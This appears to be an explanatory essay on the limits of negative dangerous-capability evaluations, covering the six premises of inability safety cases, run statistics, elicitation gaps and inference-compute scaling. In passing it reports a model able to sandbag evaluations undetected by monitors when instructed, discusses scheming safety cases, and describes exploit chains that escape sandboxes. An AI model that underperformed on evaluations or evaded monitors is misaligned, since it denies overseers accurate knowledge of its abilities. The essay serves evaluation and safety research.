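# What negative capability evaluations show when models self-improve or get large compute budgets

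## The argument from a failed test to safety

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. AI developers and government institutes run these tests on abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or carrying out AI research without human researchers. A result is negative when the system fails the tasks or scores below the level that would cause concern. Developers use negative results as evidence that a system is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release.

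Decisions depend on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a developer commits to stricter safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous abilities, tracks three areas (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). OpenAI rates its models against two levels, High and Critical.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments of words. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, usually counted in tokens. A run is one attempt at one task, and the token budget is the most tokens the model may use in that run. A model by itself only produces text, so evaluators put it in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which it can act, see what happened and act again. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through better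 prompts, tools and scaffolds or through further training.

### One test, from task to decision

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models named Sol, Terra and Luna. Before the release it had to decide whether Sol, the strongest, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach that level. It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits (ways for an attacker to use the flaws) at every level of severity, with no human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

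VulnLMP, the only test that OpenAI lists under the Critical threshold, closely resembles real conditions. Sol worked on widely used, hardened software, including browsers, with high inference compute and a scaffold that could pursue many lines of investigation in parallel over long periods. A crash counted only as a lead. For more credit, Sol had to produce reproducible evidence that the test's own verifier confirmed.

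Sol kept up research campaigns for days, reproduced crashes and traced their causes, and in its strongest runs gained some control over a program's memory. On one flaw it went further than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which had only crashed the program. But Sol never produced a full exploit chain, a series of exploits that takes an attacker from a first flaw to real control. OpenAI attributes this to poor judgement about exploits, such as which leads to pursue in depth, rather than too narrow a search.

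OpenAI therefore rated Sol High rather than Critical, and released it with safeguards to match. It extended the finding to Terra and Luna, reasoning that both are smaller and score lower on easier cyber tasks. The company writes of ruling out the Critical level in one place, but calls VulnLMP "evidence against" that rating in another. The difference matters because ruling out a level is a stronger claim than having evidence against it.

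Some thresholds are further removed from the harm. In one biology test, Sol had to predict which altered virus shells would package properly, an ability that might stand in for some kinds of dangerous design work. It scored a rank correlation of 0.529, below the "indicative" threshold of 0.600 that OpenAI had set with expert guidance. The margin, which is the distance between the measured ability and the threshold, was 0.071.

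### The six premises

Developers may use a negative result in a safety case, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In the simplest kind, the inability argument, developers argue that the system is safe because tests show it cannot do the harmful thing. This argument is attractive because nobody has to prove that the system or its users have good aims. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a very strong version as a sample claim, in which the system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it.

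A failed test does not yield that conclusion by itself. It needs six premises.

1. **Tasks.** A system able to cause the harm could do the test tasks. For GPT-5.6, this means that any model capable of a Critical-level attack would have succeeded at VulnLMP.
2. **Trials.** There were enough runs for a real ability to show. Ten attempts will usually miss an ability that succeeds once in fifty.
3. **Compute.** A larger token budget would not have turned failure into success.
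4. **Elicitation.** Nobody who will use the system can draw out much more than the evaluator did. The difference between what the two can draw out is the elicitation gap.
5. **Identity.** The system in use is the system tested. New tools or further training can make this false, and so can continual learning, in which a system changes through experience after release.
6. **Time.** The result holds until the next test, even though outsiders' methods improve in the meantime and the developer goes on building.

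The argument requires all six premises to be true. If someone were 90% sure of each, and the six were independent, the chance that all held would be about 53%. If a premise failed, the system might still be harmless for reasons unrelated to the test, but the test would no longer show that it was.

### Why success settles more than failure

One success is enough to show that a system has an ability, because having it means only that some combination of prompt, scaffold, budget and luck leads to success. Showing that the system lacks the ability would require ruling out every combination that anyone will try, and an evaluator tries only a few.

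OpenAI's next cyber assessment was easier to interpret because the result was positive. *Path to Astra* (2026), published eight weeks after the GPT-5.6 card, describes how OpenAI's new model Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built a full exploit chain from them. When the browser opened a prepared file, the chain escaped the sandbox, the sealed compartment meant to contain such code, and ran commands on the host machine. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to complete control. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later with stronger safeguards. Because Astra succeeded, the conclusion that it has these capabilities does not depend on whether the token budget was large enough. Astra is a different and stronger model than Sol, so its success does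 not refute the July finding about Sol.

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that evaluations set a lower bound on what a system can do but cannot set an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to know whether they have elicited the best possible result. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common memory error) in a benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

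Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, appears to hold the opposite view. Its paper *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound on some measure of the risk from particular models in a particular deployment. The evaluator first chooses the measure, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model inserts into company code each month. The evaluator then builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous work or contains easier parts of it, elicits the best performance on that task, and extrapolates from the score to a bound on the original measure.

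The two positions overlap. Redwood Research's bound holds only for a named deployment and named opponents, and a red team, a group that plays the attacker, stands in for those opponents. A red team of 100 full-time contractors outnumbers the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and is probably more skilled, so the terrorists will probably also fail to extract what the red team could not. No red team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, so Redwood limits the bound to stationary deployments, in which neither the model nor its surroundings change, and proposes that developers repeat the test as outside methods improve. This works only while the software stays secure on the developer's servers. Barnett and Thiergart accept the same reasoning for human misuse, in principle. Evaluators only have to beat the attackers, not find the model's limit, and they can give themselves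 advantages such as access to a version without safety training. They lose that advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that evaluators can match a nation state, and they think it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important threats.

### What the evaluator has to assume

*Declare and Justify*, a companion paper by the same two researchers (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), lists the assumptions behind a safety claim of this kind. It gives three for existing models: that the evaluators have considered every relevant way of causing harm, that the proxy tasks are a good measure of the dangerous ones, and that elicitation was adequate. It adds seven for future models, including that evaluators are tracking everything that raises ability (data and algorithms as well as computing power) and that their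 forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and defend such a list, with outside experts as reviewers, and to stop development where the defence fails. The proposal is severe because, by their own account, many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified.

The argument is harder to make when the worry is a system acting on its own. "Nobody" in the fourth premise then has to include the system itself, which might use abilities that human testers failed to elicit, or might sandbag, meaning do badly on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify the elicitation assumption in that case. Redwood Research is more hopeful and says a developer would need to show either that sandbagging is unlikely, or that the elicitation process trains against it and that such training removes it. The second option is limited in practice because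 human graders may not recognise a superhuman performance well enough to reward it, and because there may be too few training examples. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five, a model could sandbag on a single task in the test half, and training would never correct it.

The first option is weaker than it was. Redwood based it partly on the view that models at the time could barely reason about deceiving a tester. OpenAI reports that when it pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected. Astra was acting under instruction, so this is not evidence that it does so unprompted, but a developer can no longer argue that its model would be unable to.

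*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, calls existing tests "not yet sufficient to rule out" any particular harmful ability or behaviour. In another widely backed document, based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues find that evaluation methods do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before deployment. They add that when red-teaming finds no risks, the risks are not necessarily low.

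In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4, although Bengio and colleagues note that the company had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant thresholds.

Both documents predate the GPT-5.6 tests, and VulnLMP is far more demanding than the multiple-choice benchmarks that Bengio and colleagues criticise. But Bengio and colleagues also object that testers cannot foresee every way a system might fail or cause harm. This objection to the first premise applies to hard tests as much as to easy ones.

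### Whether the tasks cover the routes to harm

According to the first premise, a system that could cause the harm could also do the task, so a system that cannot do the task cannot cause the harm. This inference holds only if causing the harm requires the ability to do the task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that it fails if there is even one unanticipated route to the harm that doesn't require this ability.

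In the GPT-5.6 evaluation, for example, VulnLMP tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, but the Critical level also covers other kinds of attack, and an intruder with a stolen password needs no new exploit. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Sol on simulated network intrusions. According to OpenAI, Sol completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts. It never finished the attack on a second network with more security measures, though it reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. Those are not hardened targets, so the result does not overturn the rating. But it does mean that a model can fail to build an exploit chain and still be quite good at another kind of attack, so OpenAI needs both tests.

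Outside reviewers found a larger hole in a safety case from Google DeepMind. The company had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned system, the argument ran, would need two abilities to do so: stealth at the level of the best humans, and basic situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running). Tests on proxy tasks indicated that Gemini did not have both. A six-person team examined the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) and went looking for severe harms that had needed no stealth at all. They put forward two:

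- In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
- In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed erroneous code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

What mattered in both cases was access to a privileged channel and the failure of ordinary checks.

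The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion or 100 deaths. The CrowdStrike outage exceeded it, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity. Both incidents were accidents, whereas the safety case was about scheming, but they are still relevant because intent does not make a harmful change easier to catch. If an honest mistake can pass review, so can a deliberate change that looks like one. The reviewers also found little support for the supporting claim that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, which rested on a short paragraph of analogy, with no worked examples or formal threat modelling.

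### Early warning from easier tasks

Evaluators reply that they do not need a test for every harm if some easier ability always comes first. The procedure, as Barnett and Thiergart describe it, is to work out how future systems could do harm, identify precursor abilities that would appear before the dangerous ones, test for those, and stop or add precautions as soon as a model shows them. Google DeepMind (2025) places "early-warning evaluations" at the core of its risk assessment. The company sets an alert threshold far enough below the dangerous level that, if a model stays under it, no dangerous model should follow before the next round of tests. The alert has gone off at least once. When the company tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the model reached the threshold for chemical and biological risk, and the company added safeguards.

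The record so far gives the reply some support. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, reports two results in biology. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work. Help with writing protocols thus appeared before any measurable help with laboratory work. In cybersecurity, the easier level also came first. OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in February 2026 and announced the first Critical one about seven months later, in September.

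Two cases in which the precursor appeared before the dangerous ability do not show that it always will. The gap between them may also be shorter than the interval between tests, in which case the warning comes too late. Barnett and Thiergart describe a worse possibility, in which a single underlying improvement, such as a better method of elicitation, produces both abilities together and there is no warning. Nobody has a method for predicting the size of the gap.

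Precursor tasks can give early warning of a known danger, but only if it develops in a way that somebody has anticipated, and more frequent testing does not remove this limit. For example, stealth and situational awareness were sensible precursors for a scheming model, but a disaster like the CrowdStrike outage requires neither.

The first premise therefore holds in a restricted form. If experts know of a hard step that every attacker must get past, failure at a well-chosen task is real evidence that the system cannot cause the harm by that route. Building a working exploit for a hardened browser is such a step. For a system that acts on its own inside a company and has access to important machinery, nobody has a list of routes complete enough to support the broad claim that it cannot cause severe harm. An evaluator who accepts the narrower claim about one named route still has to show that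 the failure was genuine.

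## How much evidence a run of failures carries

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Sol attacked the better defended of two simulated networks ten times and never completed the attack. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten on average would still fail ten times in a row about a third of the time, so these failures don't establish inability. The second premise of the inability argument is that the evaluator made enough runs for a real ability to show. For the simplest kind of test, anyone can calculate how many runs that takes.

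### What zero successes rule out

A model's true success rate on a task, p, is the share of runs it would complete if the evaluator repeated the test indefinitely under the same conditions. The evaluator sees only n runs, of which k succeed, and wants to know whether p is below some safety level p0. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats this as a one-sided test. The evaluator supposes that the model is unsafe, with p at p0 or higher, and calculates how likely k or fewer successes would then be. If that probability is at most 5%, the evaluator concludes that p is below p0.

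The 5% is the maximum probability that the test will clear a model whose true rate is p0 or more. It is not the probability that this particular model is dangerous, which also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

When k is zero the calculation is short. One run fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

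p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is the highest success rate that n failures leave open at 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, so the formula comes to about 3/n once n is above 30 or so. Doctors know this as the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators require it for side effects that no trial participant suffered.

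| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate still open |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Sol's ten failed attacks are therefore compatible with a success rate of about one in four.

Whether a low success rate is tolerable depends on how often other people will try. If the true rate is 1%, someone who makes 300 runs has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who made only 100 runs would have a 37% chance of seeing only failures.

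The same formula gives the evaluator's bound and the attacker's chance of success. After n failures, the evaluator therefore still cannot exclude a success rate that would give someone else making n attempts a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out a chance above 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 times as many runs as the attacker will make, or roughly 5,800 runs against an attacker who tries 100 times. This matters most when an attacker can fail repeatedly with little consequence. Someone testing exploits on a private copy of a program pays only for computation, and nobody sees the failed attempts.

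### Planning the number of runs

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact minimum as 299 runs to bound a rate at 1% and 2,995 to bound it at 0.1%. An evaluator who makes fewer than 299 runs cannot support a claim of "below 1%" even if the model fails every run. With exactly 299 runs, a single success is enough to defeat the claim. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would produce at least one success in 26% of such tests. If the evaluator makes 473 runs and allows one success, the same model would exceed that allowance in 8% of tests.

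The power of a test is the probability that it supports a conclusion when that conclusion is true. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests and power curves for capability evaluations and apply them to published data. They find that several widely cited negative results are underpowered at the safety levels implied by the accompanying policy claims. The evaluators had too few runs to rule out the abilities at those levels, but this doesn't mean that the models had them.

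An evaluator can save runs by checking the results along the way, but only under a stopping rule fixed in advance. Stopping an ordinary test when the results look favourable invalidates the 5% guarantee. The usual rule is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. It requires an unacceptable success rate (say 1%) and a clearly acceptable one (say 0.1%). After each run, the evaluator divides the probability of the results so far if the true rate is 0.1% by their probability if it is 1%. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success multiplies it by 0.1. The evaluator clears the model if the ratio reaches 19 and declines to clear it if the ratio falls to 1/19, which holds both kinds of error to about 5%.

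With these settings, the test clears the model if the first 326 runs all fail. One success raises the number of runs needed by about 255, and two successes within the first 185 runs end the test against the model. If the true success rate is 0.1%, the test takes roughly 400 runs on average, whereas a fixed-size test of similar reliability takes 628. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

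The saving depends on the acceptable rate, and there is often no good basis for choosing one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on driver-assistance systems, argues that one way of deriving the rate in that field is arbitrary but greatly affects the amount of testing. In the example above, raising the acceptable rate from 0.1% to 0.5% increases the number of consecutive failures needed from 326 to 585.

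Developers also test for many abilities at once, which raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. If a model has 20 dangerous abilities, each exactly at the safety level, and the evaluator tests each at the 5% significance level, that chance is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. Bonferroni's divides the 5% by the number of abilities, giving 0.25% per test, which raises the zero-success requirement at a 1% rate from 299 runs to 597. Simes's is less strict when several results are strong together. A correction is needed if each clearance has its own consequence, such as dropping the safeguards for that ability. If the developer makes a single decision that requires all 20 tests to come out clean, testing each ability at 5% holds the risk of a wrong decision to 5% without a correction.

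### What counts as a run

This arithmetic assumes independent runs, but runs on the same task tend to fail together, because whatever stopped the model once will probably stop it again. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, the design effect, which equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between them. For twelve tasks with 25 runs each, a correlation of only 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.4, so the 300 runs provide about as much evidence as 88 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to a little over 3%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but positive correlation always makes an unbroken run of failures more likely than it would be with independent runs.

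A reported failure rate can depend on whether it counts prompts or responses, as Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates from this that the share of such prompts is between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters for release, and readers can't calculate it from the card.

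Evaluators can overcount trials by a much larger factor when the red-teamers are human. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has made one trial. A second trial has to start from scratch, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Kaur considers counting each prompt as a trial the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the arithmetic in their own favour. One of Sol's days-long research campaigns against hardened software likewise counts as one run, however many leads it pursued in parallel. An evaluator could perhaps complete a few dozen such campaigns, but hardly 3,000.

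The simple bound also treats all tasks as equally hard. If a model fails all three runs on each of 100 different tasks, its average success rate across the tasks is below about 1%. But three failures on a single task are consistent with a success rate of up to 63% on that task. This matters because an attacker who can choose the target can pick a task on which the model does better than average.

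Finally, the evaluator must be able to recognise a success. If graders miss half of the successes, the true bound is twice the calculated one. Missed successes are a small concern when software can check the result, as the verifier in VulnLMP did, and a larger one when experts have to judge a laboratory protocol or a research plan.

### Whether the test would have caught a capable model

Even three thousand independent failures are not evidence that a model lacks a capability if a capable model would also have failed, for example because a tool was broken or the task was impossible. Medical reviewers face the same problem when a study reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing such studies, tells them to check how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects. The rule of three accounts only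 for the number of patients.

Kaur's paper brings detection into the calculation. It compares two hypotheses about a model, H1 (elevated risk) and H0 (acceptable risk), and defines two rates for any test procedure:

- q1 is the probability that the procedure elicits harm if H1 is true.
- q0 is the probability that the procedure elicits harm if H0 is true.

In a capability evaluation, eliciting harm means getting the model to complete the dangerous task. The probability that one replication does this is q1 if the model is dangerous and q0 if it is not. If n independent replications all fail, the evaluator multiplies the earlier odds that the model is dangerous by the likelihood ratio, [(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n. Kaur expresses this evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds.

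If a procedure succeeds with probability q1 = 0.9 on a dangerous model and q0 = 0.85 on an acceptable one, a failure has probability 0.10 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by two thirds. Five failures multiply them by 0.13, which amounts to 2.92 bits of evidence. An evaluator who started at even odds would now put the chance that the model is dangerous at 12%, and one who started at four to one in favor of danger would put it at 35%. If q0 were 0.1 instead, a single failure would provide 3.17 bits. If the two rates were equal, no number of failures would provide any evidence. A high attack success rate is therefore a reason to favor a red team's method only if the method succeeds much less often on acceptable models.

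Kaur chose these figures as illustrations, and the first set makes five straight failures very unlikely with either kind of model. If the procedure works on 85% of acceptable models, such a run would happen about once in 13,000 tries with an acceptable model and once in 100,000 with a dangerous one. An evaluator who saw this should suspect a fault in the test setup before updating any odds.

For many capability tests q0 is close to zero, because a model without the ability cannot produce a working exploit by accident. The weight of a failure then depends almost entirely on q1. If q1 is 0.9, one failure cuts the odds that the model has the ability tenfold. If q1 is 0.05, the same reduction takes 45 failures.

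To estimate q1, the evaluator runs the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the procedure succeeds on them, and argues that nobody can weigh a negative result without this rate.

A positive control overestimates q1 if the model under test suspects an evaluation and holds back while the reference model does not, or if the reference model is much stronger than the models the test has to catch. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models testing as a search for the highest level of danger a system can reach. Its estimate is the highest level at which some test succeeds, so it can underestimate the danger but not overestimate it. Detection is weakest just above a threshold, where a developer most needs it. In the simplest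 version of the model, with equally sensitive tests at every level, a set of tests that catches 90% of systems one level above the threshold catches 68% of those half a level above it and 21% of those a tenth of a level above it.

There may be no positive control for a new danger. When OpenAI tested Sol, it had not yet announced any model that could build a full exploit chain. Astra could now serve as the control. If Astra regularly succeeds on a test, a later model's failure on that test would be much stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability.

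### How much evidence is enough

Kaur calculates how much evidence a decision requires from the prior odds and the harm of releasing a dangerous model relative to the harm of an unnecessary delay. If a wrong release is 100 times as harmful and the prior odds are even, the evidence must cut the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% then takes 915 trials with no harmful output. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% takes 9,204, and distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% takes 92,097. Kaur treats 100,000 trials as the practical limit for a set of prompts that software can run and score. The limit is far lower for a days-long test of autonomous hacking.

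Kaur also uses this calculation to defend ordinary safety benchmarks. On a 520-prompt benchmark, with 1% as the elevated rate and 0.5% as the acceptable one, a clean result carries 3.8 bits of evidence for safety and a single harmful output carries 2.8. One harmful output still points towards safety because a model at the elevated rate would be expected to produce about five. The principle that one success settles more than many failures does hold for rare harms. At an elevated rate of 0.01%, a single harmful output carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result.

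The principle concerns a different question, whether a model can produce the output under any procedure at all. Kaur agrees with the principle that a null result leaves the odds of this roughly unchanged. Developers who cite a clean benchmark result can make a claim, often a fairly good one, about how often the model produces the output under the test's conditions, but they can't conclude that the model is unable to produce it.

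### From the tested tasks to the rest

A bound on the success rate applies only to tasks like those in the test. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. Its score on further questions from the same set should be similar, but its success rate on real tasks may differ because they are not drawn from such a set.

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) analyzes a model that behaves differently under a condition that is rare in testing but common in use. One example is a self-driving car that engineers test almost entirely in dry weather and sell to someone who lives with snow. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 3/ε independent test inputs for a 95% chance of seeing a condition that occurs with frequency ε. If the condition occurs once in 10,000 inputs, an evaluator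 who tries 1,000 has a 90% chance of never seeing it. Choosing each input based on earlier answers doesn't solve the problem in the worst case. Srivastava constructs triggers so well scattered that m adaptive queries find one with probability at most mε.

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, another ICML paper (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026), examines whether finite tests can ever certify performance on a whole family of tasks. The answer depends on the kind of claim. Finite tests can certify a claim about average performance in several environments, such as different groups of users or kinds of software. If the environments have nothing in common, the evaluator has to test each one separately, so the amount of testing grows in proportion to their number. If they overlap, one well-chosen mixture of test items can cover them all. The amount of testing then depends mainly on the χ²-radius,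 a measure of overlap that is small when a single mixture covers every environment well. This amount grows only with the logarithm of the number of environments.

Wu and colleagues prove that an evaluator who cannot look inside a program, and can try only a small fraction of its inputs, cannot reliably establish a claim about every input. They compare a program that outputs 0 on every input with one that outputs 1 on a short hidden stretch of inputs. The evaluator will usually see only zeros from both, even after making more queries than it would take to write out the program in full. In their proof a 1 represents an error, but the proof works equally well if a 1 represents success at a dangerous task.

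The proof applies only when a program's exceptions could be anywhere, so knowing the program's structure can remove the obstacle. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones among chosen digits is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests will miss a wrong function less than one time in a thousand.

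Language models have no such guarantee, but their abilities are correlated. In *Certifiable Evaluation*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues examined the scores of 157 public models on 86 tasks and found that about eight underlying dimensions explained the pattern of scores. With tasks chosen to cover those dimensions, they could predict scores on unseen tasks within stated intervals, which contained the actual scores almost exactly as often as intended. They also proved that a benchmark with fewer tasks than dimensions cannot support useful predictions of this kind.

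This is some reason to think that a model that fails a broad set of hard cyber tasks will also fail similar ones. It is weaker evidence about a new dangerous ability, which may depend on something the 86 tasks didn't measure. Wu and colleagues suggest that evaluators state the assumptions about the task family on which their guarantee depends. A negative result is hard to use if they aren't stated.

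### What more runs cannot change

Even if the runs are independent and the tasks are perfectly chosen, every run uses the same token budget and scaffold. The success rate p describes the model under those conditions, and more runs only estimate the same p more precisely. If a task takes ten times as many tokens as the budget allows, p is zero, and 3,000 failures will confirm that without showing whether the model would succeed with enough tokens.

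More runs of GPT-4 Turbo with its first scaffold would have narrowed the margin of error around its 5% score, but they would not have shown that it could reach 71% with a better scaffold.

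## How measured ability grows with inference compute

In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published results from raising the token budgets on some of their private hacking tests. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of its tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens. An evaluator who capped attempts at 10 million would have recorded failures on these tasks.

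The third premise of the inability argument, that a larger budget would have changed nothing, is false for those tasks. On other tasks, a budget hundreds of times larger makes almost no difference.

### From a single score to a curve

A capability curve is measured performance plotted against inference compute. The usual way to draw one, which McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) follow in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, is to let every run go on for a long time and note how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. The height of the curve at a budget of t tokens is

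S(t) = (1/N) × Σ s_i · 1(κ_i ≤ t),

where N is the number of runs, s_i is the final score of run i (1 for success, 0 for failure) and κ_i is the token count at which the run first reached that score. The last factor is 1 if the run got there within t tokens and 0 if it didn't. Suppose that three of five runs succeed, after 2 million, 9 million and 30 million tokens, and that two are still failing at 50 million. The curve stands at 20% from 2 million tokens, 40% from 9 million and 60% from 30 million. With a cap of 10 million, the evaluator would have reported 40%.

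One set of long runs can therefore also give the score at every smaller budget. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, points out (2026) that this works only if the model would have behaved the same way under the smaller budget. A model that knows its budget may plan differently when it has less to use, as a person does with less time to finish a job. It is unclear how much this matters in practice.

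If a model's score is still rising with inference compute when the runs stop, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. But if the score levels off early, METR considers a single score at a fixed budget good enough for most purposes.

An evaluator can use tokens serially, on one long run in which the model explores, notices mistakes and fixes them. Long runs soon exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, so the scaffold replaces the older part of the record with a summary, a step evaluators call compaction. The evaluator can instead use the tokens in parallel, on several shorter runs that each start from scratch, and count the task as solved if any run succeeds.

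More parallel runs raise the chance of at least one success but don't change the success rate of each run. Giving each run more tokens can raise that rate. AISI's test The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports that no model completed it with a budget of fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten runs of 10 million tokens each should therefore be expected to fail, while a single run of 100 million could succeed.

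### Larger budgets in hacking tests

AISI and Irregular found that models released in November 2025 could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow, while models released earlier gained less. Both organisations used some form of compaction. Irregular set its cap at 1,000 turns, where in each turn the model acts once and sees the result.

Evaluators had some reason to set smaller caps. Until late 2025, most models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from errors, so a larger budget mainly raised the cost of an evaluation without improving the results much.

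On AISI's tasks, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a capability threshold. That increase takes about 4.6 doublings, each adding between five and six points. The first doubling requires 2 million extra tokens per run, and the last requires 25 million. There is never a clear point at which to stop testing on such a curve, because doubling the budget again always adds a few more points.

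Individual runs were still inexpensive. A run under AISI's 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, while Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100 per run. Most of an evaluation's expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

AISI cautions that the samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that it cannot say how much of the gain comes from the scaffold rather than the model. By July, the newest models it tested scored even higher at budgets above 100 million tokens.

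### The same experiment in other fields

McFadyen and colleagues, who are mostly at AISI, tested whether the effect extends beyond hacking. They took three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), and ran all six on five benchmarks with one simple scaffold:

- TerminalBench, which consists of jobs at a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of software engineering problems
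- FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems
- HealthBench, a set of medical conversations from which they took the hard ones
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines

Each model made ten runs per task. In five of them the researchers told it whether each answer was correct, and in the other five they only acknowledged the submission. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but the run ended early if a second model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent. The researchers also reused AISI's existing data from The Last Ones and from 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string.

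They then compared the score at the budget that published evaluations usually allow with the score at their own, larger cap.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
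| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

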